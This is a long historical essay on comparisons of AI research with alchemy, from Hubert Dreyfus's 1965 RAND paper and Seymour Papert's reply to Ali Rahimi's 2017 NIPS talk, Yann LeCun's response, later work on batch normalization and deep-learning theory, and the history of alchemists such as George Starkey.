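# The comparison of AI with alchemy, from Hubert Dreyfus in 1965 to Ali Rahimi in 2017 and after

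## Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 paper, its critics and its later record

Alchemy was the premodern practice of working on metals and other substances, best known for trying to turn base metals such as lead into gold. Critics have compared artificial intelligence (AI) research with alchemy since 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the word in the title of a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research organization in California. The machine-learning researcher Ali Rahimi revived the comparison in 2017, but his complaint and the kind of AI he was criticizing were both different.

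Symbolic AI, in which programmers write out symbols and the rules for handling them, dominated the field in the 1960s. As Brey explains in *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001), a symbolic program processes the word "dog" by its form alone, without understanding what it means. Rahimi was talking about deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on examples. Instead of programmers writing the rules, a training procedure adjusts the network's numbers, often billions of them, to reduce its errors. Dreyfus thought researchers were working at the wrong level; he did not complain that they failed to understand their programs.

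### Four predictions and a pattern

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) starts from a 1957 talk by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. Simon predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics found valuable. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

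Eight years later, there had been little progress. The chess program that Simon wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw played poor but legal chess, and in October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had praised a theorem-proving program for what he thought was a new proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, but Dreyfus used a history of mathematics to trace the proof to Pappus, around 300 AD.

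Dreyfus found the same pattern of early success followed by difficulty across most of the field. In game playing, Arthur Samuel's checkers program had beaten a former Connecticut champion, but chess programs had barely improved since the mid-1950s. In problem solving, Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica* in 1957, yet by 1962 Newell admitted that most of the problems of organizing such programs remained at least partly unsolved. Translation began with a working mechanical dictionary in 1954. Five government agencies then spent about $16 million on it and mostly learned how hard syntax and meaning are. Pattern recognition never had an easy early success. In 1957 one researcher expected that in about two years a machine would be able to read a whole page at a glance, but in 1963 another saw no versatile print reader coming.

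A decade of slow progress can have ordinary causes, such as small machines, bugs or too few programmers. Dreyfus needed a reason to think that the trouble would last, and he looked for it in how people perform the same tasks.

### The undefended rook

His best example comes from Simon's own data, the transcript of a chess player thinking aloud. The player first notices that one of his opponent's rooks has no defender. Only then does he work through sequences of moves, such as a pawn push that allows a queen check if the bishop retreats. Dreyfus calls this second activity "counting out" and grants that computers can do it, but he wants to know how the player came to notice the rook. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a person considers fewer than 100 positions in analyzing a move, and this player still had many to consider after he noticed the rook, so he can hardly have checked every piece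 and every possible defender first. Dreyfus argues that cues from all over the board drew the player's attention to one area while staying at the margin of his awareness, like a ticking clock that one notices only when it stops. He calls this "fringe consciousness", a phrase he takes from William James.

A defender of Simon could reply that the player searched unconsciously. Dreyfus asks why a fast and accurate unconscious search would stop at the rook and leave the rest to slow, awkward, conscious calculation.

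The second ability is telling the essential from the accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon had described a program that planned solutions to logic problems using twelve permitted operations. Before writing it, they sorted the operations into eight "essential" ones, which make large changes to an expression, and four "inessential" ones. Dreyfus thought this sorting was the insight, and the programmers had supplied it. A program that did its own sorting would need another program to determine what matters, and that program would need another.

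The third is ambiguity tolerance. Dreyfus draws on Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a machine translation researcher who had turned against the field's more ambitious goals. Bar-Hillel's example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," said of a child's toy box. Any reader knows that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would let a computer work this out, because the facts that might bear on such a sentence are endless. Dreyfus adds that people resolve ambiguity only as far as the situation requires. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, and it is precise enough for both.

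From these abilities he drew a map of intelligent activity in four areas.

| Area | Examples | Prospects for digital computers, according to Dreyfus |
|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Good |
| II. Non-formal | Natural language, riddles, ill-defined problems | None |
| III. Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, logic with a known procedure | Good; the field's only unqualified successes |
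| IV. Complex formal | Chess, Go, theorems in mathematics that has no decision procedure | Slight |

Much of Dreyfus's argument depends on discontinuities between the areas of intelligence. Simon and his colleagues saw intelligence as a continuum, on which any advance was progress toward human intelligence. If the areas are discontinuous, success with checkers is no evidence of likely success with chess. Dreyfus compared the optimists to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress toward the moon.

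### The alchemy passage

The last three pages make the same point through a historical comparison with alchemy. Alchemists learned to distill mercury from what looked like dirt. According to Dreyfus, this real achievement made them so confident that several hundred fruitless years of trying to turn lead into gold could not convince them that transmuting one metal into another is impossible by chemical means. He imagines an alchemist who has produced "many beautifully colored solutions but not a speck of gold" and who thinks a critic is petty for pointing out the lack of gold.

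Dreyfus writes that people did eventually make gold from lead, but only after they had given up work on the alchemical level and reached the chemical level "or the even deeper level of the nucleus." The comparison therefore leaves open the possibility of thinking machines. He had already granted that the brain is a physical device that produces intelligent behavior, and he saw no reason why people should not someday build something like it. He claimed that rules and discrete symbols on a digital computer were the wrong place to look for intelligence, as retorts were the wrong place to look for gold, and that more work there would produce more results like the alchemists' colored solutions. In the meantime, he recommended teams of people and computers. He thought a chess player who found the interesting part of the board himself and let a machine count out the moves would be "a formidable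 opponent."

In a footnote, Dreyfus extended the joke by rewriting a passage from the opening of Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman's anthology *Computers and Thought* (1963) as if an alchemist had written it. Feigenbaum and Feldman had conceded that existing programs stood at the low end of the continuum of intelligence. They urged researchers to keep working toward the milestone of human intelligence, since no evidence, argument or theorem had shown an insurmountable hurdle on the way. In Dreyfus's version, the continuum of intelligence became a continuum of substances and the milestone became the philosopher's stone, but the assurance that nobody had proved the goal impossible stayed almost word for word.

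The parody is fair, because the lack of a proof of impossibility is a poor reason for optimism. But it is also too easy, because most research that later succeeded lacked such a proof too. Someone could have written the same footnote against powered flight in 1900. The alchemists look foolish because we now know chemistry. Dreyfus had no comparable theory of intelligence, only the observation that progress had slowed and an account of how thinking feels to the person doing it.

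### RAND and the reply from MIT

Students at MIT, where Dreyfus taught, had been telling him that computers were making his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete. According to Brey, he began to discuss this with his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND, and through him RAND hired Dreyfus as a consultant to evaluate the AI research that Newell and Simon were leading there. Dreyfus's paper attacked AI, and RAND released it despite vigorous criticism and objections from Newell and Simon. According to the Wikipedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Paul Armer thought he was hiring an impartial critic. He held the paper back for a time but published it after deciding that an unwelcome conclusion was no reason not to, and it sold very well.

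Some practitioners responded by likening Dreyfus to the seventeenth-century philosophers who denied that a vacuum could exist, as the historian Judith Grabiner recounts in *Computers and the Nature of Man* (1986). The longest reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) by the MIT mathematician Seymour Papert, is rude, funny and often right.

Some of Papert's criticism corrects factual errors. Dreyfus had accused Simon of keeping quiet about his chess program's failures and then publishing an article in October 1962 that made it sound as if a program would soon be chess champion. Papert points out that the article reported an experiment in which people followed a set of rules to find chess combinations. He adds that four months later Newell, Shaw and Simon called the existing chess programs mediocre in print. Dreyfus himself quotes that verdict a few pages after accusing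 them of silence.

Papert's weightier complaint is about Dreyfus's evidence. Dreyfus drew most of his examples from *Computers and Thought*, which collected some of the earliest and simplest programs in the field, and Papert suspected that bugs had crippled several of them. Dreyfus also treated the difficulties that Newell and Simon reported for particular programs as obstacles for every possible program. The point in the memo that has aged best is that Dreyfus did not ask what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Papert writes that Dreyfus's theory "takes account of no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'!"

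Papert also thought that Dreyfus held machines to a superhuman standard. Dreyfus had argued that a computer betting on horses cannot consider every fact that might matter, such as whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod, and so will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that any intelligent person will also sometimes do worse than another. Nor did he accept that a chess player's experience settles how the player's brain works, since the sky looks smoothly blue even though the retina that sees it is a mosaic of separate cells. Chess programs already had a part that picked out the plausible moves before the search began. Papert compared this part to Dreyfus's "zeroing in", though he warned against pressing the analogy.

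Papert answered the charge of stagnation by comparing AI to aviation. Around 1900, the people who advanced flight built whole airplanes and flew them. By the 1960s, a metallurgist or a mathematician might make a basic contribution to aviation without being able to build or fly an airplane. Papert argued that AI was likewise moving from complete programs that displayed some intelligence to narrow technical problems, and that an outsider who looked only for intelligent machines would mistake this maturing for a standstill. He compared this mistake to judging workers in aerodynamics "by their ability to fly."

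That explains why a healthy field might look stalled from outside. It does not show that AI in 1968 was healthy, because people who specialize in a dead end also divide their work into technical problems. Anyone could see that airplanes already flew, while AI researchers had programs that played checkers, did some geometry, and by then played chess fairly well.

Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and in 1967 it beat him soundly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game under a phrase from the 1965 paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess." Dreyfus protested that he had made a statement of fact, not a prediction. The original sentence gives him some support, since it opens with "Still" and comes at the end of a review of the programs of the day, none of which played well. But he used that review to conclude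 that the boundary was near, and he had called the attempt to program complex formal systems with methods borrowed from informal thinking "doomed to failure." Papert argued that if Mac Hack was a significant advance, Dreyfus's way of reading the evidence had misled him within two years. If it was not, Papert argued, then by "intelligence" Dreyfus meant something beyond decent tournament chess, and researchers who hoped only for ordinary human competence were not deluded.

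### The later record

All four of Simon's predictions missed their date, as Dreyfus expected. The machines got there later, though, and they were digital computers.

Computers beat the best players at chess before Go, and they did it in the way least favorable to Dreyfus's argument. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after Simon's talk. It won mainly by counting out, examining up to 200 million positions a second and scoring them with criteria that people had largely chosen. Examining more positions was enough, as Papert had suggested it might be, without a move to a deeper level. Go needed more than counting out. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined search with neural networks. One network did roughly the job of the glance that found the rook, proposing promising moves before the search examined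 them.

Machine translation, which Dreyfus placed in the area with no prospects, is now routine, and current language models easily handle the box-in-the-pen example. AI has advanced even further in mathematics since the Pappus proof. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the motion of fluids. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes it as the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. On November 20 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Yates reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that the proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer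 can check each step. The next day, two organizations that support Lean endorsed the proof of the classical conjecture.

This was a team of man and computer, as Dreyfus had recommended, but he had expected the human partner to supply the insight. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting toward the real problem, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

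His claim about digital computers was therefore wrong, but his claim about levels held up better. Programmers never wrote down the rules by which a reader picks the right kind of pen. Modern translation systems learn from enormous amounts of text to separate the essential from the inessential, which Newell, Shaw and Simon had to do by hand. Dreyfus also quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had speculated about a computer in which "single components do not carry out simple, easily described functions" and which worked naturally with patterns and vague similarities. That describes a neural network fairly well, since a single number inside one seldom has a function that anyone can state. Shannon and Dreyfus both expected such a computer to be a new type of machine, but neural networks run on digital chips, as very long series of ordinary multiplications and additions.

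Dreyfus had considered something close to deep learning, simulating the brain on a digital computer, and put it aside. He accepted that a computer could in principle do this by solving the equations that describe the brain, but nobody knew the equations, and solving even the simplest would take far too long. Deep learning got around both obstacles with units much cruder than neurons, connection strengths set by training, and fifty years of faster hardware. Frank Rosenblatt had been building simple learning networks since the late 1950s, so the idea was already available in 1965, but Dreyfus's bibliography lists nothing by Rosenblatt.

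Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh reviewed Dreyfus's paper as a forecast in *AI prediction case study 2* (2013). They were impressed that an outsider had seen so many of the field's difficulties, and thought he went wrong mostly by pushing his predictions to extremes. Their assessment still seems about right, though the extreme predictions look more mistaken now than in 2013.

In a 1988 essay, Dreyfus and his brother described two schools of AI that had competed since the 1950s, one built on logic and problem solving, the other on statistics and learning. They had more sympathy for the second school, which included neural networks, but doubted that networks would succeed either. They argued that a network trained on examples will extend them to new cases in some way, but that there is no guarantee it will do so as a person would unless it shares a good deal of human life,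 including needs, emotions and a body like ours. Language models have none of these, yet they can translate and prove theorems.

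## Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht's 2017 talk, Yann LeCun's reply and the work that followed

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted the Test of Time award at NIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, for a paper that he and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, had published ten years earlier. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he told the audience. Rahimi never mentions Dreyfus in the published text of the talk. Dreyfus had complained that AI was producing little, whereas Rahimi was describing methods that clearly worked and complained that researchers could not explain why they succeeded, or why they sometimes stopped succeeding.

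### The prize paper and the rigor police

The winning paper, *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, greatly reduced the computation needed for kernel methods. A kernel method makes a prediction for a new case *x* by comparing it with every example *x*ᵢ in the training set and adding up the weighted results, f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), where k measures similarity and the α's are learned weights. Learning the weights normally means comparing every example with every other, which takes about five billion comparisons for 100,000 examples.

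Rahimi and Recht replaced the similarity measure with an average over random functions, such as cosine waves of random direction and frequency, which they drew without looking at the data. The prediction is then a weighted sum of those functions, with one weight per function regardless of the size of the training set.

The error of such an average shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of functions, so getting the similarities right to within one percent takes tens of thousands of them. In the experiments a few hundred were enough, even though so few approximate the kernel poorly. The reason Rahimi and Recht had given therefore could not fully explain why the method worked.

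Rahimi told the audience that he and Recht looked for a better explanation out of fear. He remembered NIPS in those years as having "rigor police", colleagues known for hard questions, and he and Recht did not want to give them an explanation they knew was shaky. This led to *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (Rahimi and Recht, 2008), which directly bounded the method's error on new data in terms of the number of examples and the number of random functions.

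Rahimi thought the field had lost this habit. He granted that alchemy "worked", and Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* reports that he credited it with metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines. But alchemists also believed in transmutation, and he said scientists had to throw out most alchemical theories before modern physics and chemistry could begin. He said alchemy was fine for a photo-sharing service, but he wanted "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge" for systems that govern health care and civil debate.

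Synced described Rahimi's worry as the black-box problem, the difficulty of explaining why a model gave a particular output. Hutson, in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, a news article in *Science*, distinguishes that problem from Rahimi's. Rahimi was asking why some training methods and network designs work and others do not, and someone could answer that without being able to explain any particular decision a network makes.

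### Where gradient descent stalls

Rahimi's first technical target was gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers in the direction that most reduces its error. His example, which he presented as benign, was training a two-layer network with no nonlinear parts. Such a network multiplies its input by one matrix and then by another, and training has to make the product of the two equal a given matrix. Gradient descent made quick progress and then appeared to stop well short of the solution.

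The given matrix had a condition number of 10²⁰. The condition number is the ratio of the most to the least that a matrix can stretch a vector. A simpler problem shows why a large one causes trouble. Suppose the error is ½(x² + y²/10,000), a long, narrow valley with curvature 1 across it and 1/10,000 along it. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum in each direction by 1 minus the product of the step size and the curvature. *What's so hard about optimizing deep networks?* (Recht, 2016), an earlier talk, used the same formula. With a step size of 1, x reaches zero in one step, while y shrinks by only 0.01% per step and takes about 23,000 steps to fall tenfold. Larger steps barely help, because above a step size of 2 the method overshoots in the x direction by more each time and the error grows without limit. With a step size of 1, the total error drops steeply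 and then appears to level off.

Training adjusts each layer of the two-layer network in proportion to the weights in the other. Parts of the matrix that stretch vectors only slightly need small weights in both layers, so the network learns them very slowly.

Ordinary double-precision arithmetic carries about 16 significant digits, so a part of the matrix 10²⁰ times smaller than the largest disappears into the rounding error, and a network that ignored it would lose nothing measurable. A colleague told Rahimi and Recht that the figure seemed high. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), a blog post they published days after the talk, they report that a condition number of 10⁵ produces similar behavior, so the demonstration still holds. A problem with that condition number is hard for plain gradient descent, but numerical analysts have long had methods that take curvature into account and handle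 it far better.

The behavior in Rahimi's example had also been largely explained before his talk. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2014 that solved the training of such linear networks exactly, under simplifying assumptions, and found that they learn the parts with the largest stretch first and the others in sequence. The example is therefore weak evidence that nobody understands deep learning. It better illustrates the kind of small experiment Rahimi wanted more of, since a newcomer can learn from it that a plateau need not be a minimum.

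He also described a case in which a change to the way a software library rounded numbers had ruined a colleague's training run. The cause turned out to be a bug that rounded a setting of 0.999 to 1, an invalid value that led to divisions by zero. The addendum acknowledges the bug but stands by two other cases, in which just adding numbers in a different order led training to a very different solution.

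The addendum's more interesting argument about gradient descent is that practitioners adjust a network's design until gradient descent or a related method can train it, so the surviving designs are the ones that suit those methods. Switching to a faster optimizer may then lower the error in training but raise it on new data. If Rahimi and Recht are right, gradient descent succeeds partly because people kept the networks it could train.

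### Batch normalization

Rahimi's other example, batch normalization, was harder to dismiss. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced the technique in 2015. It adds layers to a network that, during training, adjust the network's internal signals using statistics from each small batch of examples. For each signal, the added layer subtracts the batch's average and divides by its spread, so that the signal has mean zero and variance one, and then rescales it with two numbers that the network learns. Networks with these layers train faster and more reliably, and by 2018 most deep-learning models used them by default.

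Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the benefit to reducing "internal covariate shift". Whenever training changes the early layers, the later layers receive differently distributed inputs and have to readjust. Normalizing the signals was supposed to keep those distributions stable. Rahimi complained that nobody had shown that the shift slows training down, or that batch normalization reduces it, or even quite what it is. He had meant to add that the technique works amazingly well in practice, but according to the addendum he left the sentence out through "stage panic", which made the passage sound more dismissive than he intended.

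### LeCun's reply and Rahimi's answer

Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook and a pioneer of the networks used for image recognition, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong.

LeCun argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. The lens and the telescope preceded optics, the steam engine preceded thermodynamics, the airplane preceded aerodynamics, radio and data communication preceded information theory, and the computer preceded computer science. He attributed this order to theorists, who left to themselves study simple phenomena and take on a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He compared complaining that deep learning lacks a theory to criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz.

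LeCun also thought the complaint dangerous. Neural networks offered no guarantee that training would find a good solution, although in practice it often did. He wrote that the same attitude had led the field to neglect them for more than ten years in favor of methods with better theorems, and he compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light because the light is better there. The methods he named included "1957-style random feature methods", a dig at the paper that had won the prize. He concluded that Rahimi should stop complaining and work on the theory himself.

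LeCun's argument about the lost decade is serious because it points to a harm from demanding explanations first. Small datasets and slow computers also held neural networks back, but the field would have made its position worse if it rejected good empirical results because they lacked proofs. It is less clear that Rahimi had asked for such results to be rejected. In the addendum, he and Recht call for "more effort in justification, not less invention." Still, LeCun had some excuse for hearing a demand for theorems, since Rahimi had recalled the rigor police fondly.

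*Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a post on the theoretical computer science blog Windows on Theory, agreed that a lack of theory should not hold up practice. But it argued that someone who wants to map the terrain, rather than find particular keys, does well to start where it is easiest to see and work outward.

Rahimi gave a mild answer in *Response to Yann LeCun*. Another researcher, Moritz Hardt, had told him a year earlier to fix what he did not like. Rahimi had found the task too large for a small group, and the talk was a plea for help. He thought the problem was teaching, not a shortage of theory, and wrote that "Math for math's sake won't help." People like LeCun had built their intuitions by running more experiments than almost anyone else, while newcomers heard only about entire models and had no small building blocks to reason with. He wanted the experts to pass on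 their knowledge through simple experiments and theorems. He also said that alchemical ways of working were important because they "speed us up".

Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than their first exchange suggested. Both valued understanding and thought tinkering deserved respect, and neither wanted practice to wait for proofs. Synced reports that LeCun also agreed about teaching, but warned that simple theorems about neural networks may not exist, just as there is no general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity. His objection applies to only half of Rahimi's request, since a simple experiment can be informative even without a simple theorem. LeCun never accepted the word "alchemy". According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Perhaps AI Is Modern Alchemy. And That's Not a Bad Thing*, he argued in a later talk that deep learning is an engineering science, in which people invent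 things by intuition, tinkering and luck, and that Rahimi had confused this with alchemy.

### Testing the explanation

Within months, Santurkar, Tsipras and two colleagues at MIT studied how batch normalization helps optimization, the kind of work Rahimi had asked for. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), they cite the talk and thank Rahimi and Recht for comments on a draft.

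If batch normalization helps by keeping the inputs to each layer stable, then making them unstable again should remove the benefit. The team trained a standard image-recognition network in three versions: plain, with batch normalization, and with batch normalization followed by random noise. The noise's average and spread changed at every training step, so the layers received less stable inputs than in the plain network. The noisy version still trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and both did much better than the plain one. The plain network could not train at all when the team added the same noise to it.

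A defender of the original idea could object that the average and spread of the signals are the wrong things to measure, so the team also tried a definition closer to what training does. They computed a layer's next adjustment, updated all the earlier layers, computed the adjustment again and compared the two. By this measure, batch normalization often made the shift worse. A 25-layer linear network had almost no shift throughout training without batch normalization, but with it the adjustments before and after the update were nearly unrelated. The normalized networks still reached lower error.

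Santurkar and colleagues proposed another explanation, that batch normalization makes the error surface smoother. The best direction at one point remains a good one further along, so training can safely take larger steps. They measured this effect and proved that, under stated conditions, adding one batch normalization layer produces it. Other ways of normalizing the signals helped about as much, even when they made the inputs less stable than in a plain network. They suggest that the success of batch normalization may have been "somewhat serendipitous."

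The negative result seems to me more secure than the positive account, because the noise experiment is simple and hard to explain away. The field had spent three years repeating an explanation that such an experiment could undermine. Kohler, Daneshmand and colleagues soon offered another positive account in *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018). They attributed the speed to the way the technique separates the length of a set of weights from its direction, so that training can adjust each independently. The two accounts may be compatible.

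### Gains that went away

With D. Sculley and two other colleagues, Rahimi wrote *Winner's Curse?* (2018), a short paper arguing that experimental standards had not kept up with the pace of results. *Winner's Curse?* blames a culture that rewards "wins", meaning new methods that beat old ones on a benchmark. Lin (2018) called the practice "leaderboard chasing" and noted that some public rankings track progress to the fifth decimal place.

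One of the paper's examples concerns language models. Researchers had published a series of increasingly elaborate network designs, each apparently better than the last. But they had tuned the newer designs more carefully, adjusting settings that people choose before training, such as the step size. When another group tuned all the designs equally well, the best results came from one that had hardly changed since 1997. In machine translation, researchers removed most of the parts from a leading system and found that it translated better. Rahimi wanted ablation, which means removing parts one at a time to see what each contributes, to become routine. He also wanted authors to break results down by type of case, since an average can improve while some cases get worse.

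Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, discuss both the language-model example and the batch normalization story. They observe that the original batch normalization paper gives no way to measure the shift it describes, and that a later paper nonetheless calls the shift's harmful effect well known. They object to presenting a guess as an explanation, but would let authors speculate freely if they label it as speculation. Their example of good practice is the paper that introduced dropout, a technique of randomly switching off parts of a network during training. That paper compares dropout at length to sexual reproduction, but in a section marked "Motivation".

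Lipton and Steinhardt also show why more mathematics would not have answered Rahimi's complaint. An experienced colleague once advised Lipton to add equations to a paper because reviewers like them. The paper that introduced Adam, a very widely used variant of gradient descent, included a theorem about a class of simpler problems that excludes training deep networks. The proof later turned out to be wrong, but Adam still worked in practice. Lipton and Steinhardt call such decorative mathematics "mathiness", and Steinhardt admits to having done it himself.

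Readers of Lipton and Steinhardt's drafts objected that researchers might learn more by working quickly and messily than by working slowly and carefully. The 2012 paper that set off the boom in deep learning combined several techniques without testing them separately, and some later proved unnecessary. Lipton and Steinhardt admit that waiting for those tests would probably not have been worth it, given how striking the results were and how much computation each experiment required. But they argue that most papers don't have this excuse and that a few extra days of experiments would often be enough. They add that careful experimental studies of how to train deep networks had helped make the boom possible.

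### The 2026 case for a theory

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of deep learning is now taking shape. They call it "learning mechanics" and expect it to resemble physics, with approximate laws about overall quantities, tested by experiment, and much less emphasis on worst-case guarantees. Their evidence includes problems that can be solved exactly, like the linear networks above, and the simpler behavior of networks in the limit of infinite size. They also cite regularities in real networks, which are easier to judge.

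The best known are the scaling laws. Within a family of models, error on new data falls predictably along a power-law curve as developers increase computing power, data and network size. Developers already use these curves to decide how to spend a computing budget.

Another regularity concerns the narrow valley in Rahimi's first example, where a step size above 2 made the error explode. In general, the limit on the step size is 2 divided by the steepest curvature. When researchers train real networks by gradient descent on the full dataset, the steepest curvature rises until the step size is almost exactly at this limit, and then stays near that level. Just beyond the limit, the network starts to oscillate, and the oscillations push it toward flatter regions, which lowers the curvature again. This keeps the error from exploding, as textbook reasoning about a simple valley would predict it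 should. Theorists can now predict the path of training in this regime quite closely.

Theory has also reduced the computation needed for tuning. The best step size usually changes as a network gets wider, so developers would have to search for it again at full size, where each trial takes a lot of computation. Theorists worked out how to scale the settings with width so that the best value stays nearly constant, which lets developers find it on a small network and reuse it on a large one. This is the clearest case in the paper of an explanation replacing trial and error, although the mathematics strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks and does not fully explain how well the method works on real ones. There are also signs that quite different networks learn similar things. For instance, image generators with different designs produce nearly identical pictures when they start from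 the same random noise.

The authors openly acknowledge many gaps. Nobody knows why error follows a power law, and no theory can reliably predict how steep the curve will be for a realistic model before someone measures it. There is a good explanation for why curvature levels off in realistic networks, but not for why it rises. It is unclear why Adam beats plain gradient descent at training language models. There is no general solvable model of a network that is both deep and nonlinear, and no adequate account of which properties of natural images and text let networks learn from them. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic response by a researcher in the area, reports that its author has not yet found a satisfying theory of data either.

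Nine years after Rahimi's talk, Simon and colleagues cite it and largely accept his description of everyday practice. They write that the training and use of large models "remains more alchemy than science."

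## What the history of alchemy, steam engines and flight shows

Rahimi contrasted alchemy with the sciences that replaced it, and LeCun answered with a list of machines that worked before anyone had a theory to explain them. LeCun's history needs some correction, but Rahimi's needs more, because historians have largely rewritten the history of alchemy since the 1980s.

### Alchemists had theories

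The popular picture of an alchemist mixing a little of this and a little of that and hoping for gold is far from the truth, according to Lawrence Principe's *The Secrets of Alchemy* (2013). Principe, who has doctorates in both chemistry and the history of science, places the beginning of alchemy in Roman Egypt, probably in the third century AD, when craft recipes came together with Greek ideas about matter. Craftsmen already knew that the vapor from a heated zinc ore turned copper golden (they were making brass) and that mercury and arsenic vapors turned it silvery. Zosimos of Panopolis, who wrote around 300 AD, described apparatus for exposing one substance to the vapors of another. Principe suggests that these color changes may have led Zosimos to look for a similar process that would change the metal itself.

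Later alchemists thought metals were compounds of two ingredients they called mercury and sulfur, mixed in varying proportions. Mining seemed to support this theory. As Distillations' *Gold, Secrecy, and Prestige* explains, lead ore often contained silver and silver ore often contained gold, as if heat and water underground were slowly turning base metals into nobler ones. If metals were compounds, making gold would only require changing the proportions. The theory was false, because lead and gold are elements, but it was reasonable to believe.

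Alchemists had explanations, but their explanations failed. The comparison with alchemy therefore doesn't quite fit Rahimi's main complaint, that deep learning had methods without explanations. It fits batch normalization much better, because researchers had a plausible theory of that method which failed a test. It also fits Dreyfus's charge that AI researchers held a mistaken theory of intelligence.

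### Starkey's notebooks

In 1650, people did not generally separate alchemy from chemistry as we do. Principe and William Newman, a historian at Indiana University, studied how seventeenth-century writers used the two words. They report in *Alchemy vs. chemistry* (1998) that "alchemy" was not widely restricted to making gold until the end of the century, "if even then". They attribute the change mainly to the textbook author Nicolas Lemery, who relied on a false interpretation of *al*, the Arabic word for "the".

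One of the best records of a laboratory from this period comes from George Starkey, an American who moved to London in 1650 and published under the name Eirenaeus Philalethes. Newman and Principe analyzed his London notebooks in *Alchemy Tried in the Fire*. Starkey started from what earlier authors had written, made a conjecture, tried it in the laboratory and wrote down his conclusion. According to a 2003 review of the book in *American Scientist*, he even tested ideas that he thought God had revealed to him, and not all of them worked. He also compared the weight of what went into a reaction with the weight of what came out, a practice he took from the Flemish physician Joan Baptista Van Helmont, who held that weight is always conserved. Newman and Principe suggest that the practice passed from Starkey to the Paris chemist Wilhelm Homberg, and from him to Antoine Lavoisier, who usually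 gets the credit for it.

Alchemists had a good test of success, too, and a golden color was not enough to pass it. To test a metal for gold, an assayer melts a weighed sample with lead in a porous cup under a stream of air. The lead and other base metals oxidize and soak into the cup, leaving a bead of silver and gold. The assayer then dissolves the silver in nitric acid and weighs the gold that remains.

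But careful weighing could still lead to a wrong conclusion. Van Helmont planted a five-pound willow in 200 pounds of dried soil and gave it nothing but water for five years. By then the tree weighed about 169 pounds and the soil had lost only about two ounces, so he concluded that wood is made of water. He did not realize that the tree took much of its substance from the air, although he coined the word "gas".

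Robert Boyle, whom textbooks call the father of chemistry, learned much of his method from Starkey and rarely acknowledged it. He also pursued transmutation, and one of his notebooks, Lives and Letters' *Workdiary WD18*, contains a recipe for making silver as heavy as gold. Isaac Newton was another serious alchemist, and according to Discover's *Isaac Newton, World's Most Famous Alchemist*, he got his recipe for the philosophers' stone from Boyle. Their work makes it hard to treat alchemy as the opposite of science.

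A fairer charge against alchemists is secrecy. Starkey's notebooks are plain, but in his books he wrote in allegories and left out steps and ingredients. Principe gives an older example from John of Rupescissa, a fourteenth-century friar. His recipe for a white mercury compound fails in a modern laboratory when followed exactly, because the list of ingredients leaves out common salt, which the recipe needs. John may have left the salt out on purpose, or his saltpeter may have been impure enough to supply it without his noticing. The second possibility closely resembles the case of the language models whose apparent progress came largely from better tuning.

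### Why gold-making fell out of favor

Dreyfus described alchemists as people who would not give up despite centuries of failure. But the chemists who gave up gold-making in the early eighteenth century had no decisive new evidence against it. According to Distillations, members of the new scientific academies wanted chemistry to be respectable, so they ridiculed gold-making, which had a reputation for fraud, before anyone had a scientific reason to think it impossible.

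The idea returned in the 1850s, when some well-regarded chemists again suspected that metals were compounds. The Academy of Sciences in Paris set up a committee to examine the claims of Cyprien Théodore Tiffereau, a photographer who said he had turned silver into gold in Mexico. Neither he nor anyone else could repeat the result in Paris. In 1891 he proposed that microbes had turned the silver into gold and that the Paris air lacked them. Principe tells the story without mockery, but Tiffereau is a good example of the stubbornness Dreyfus had in mind.

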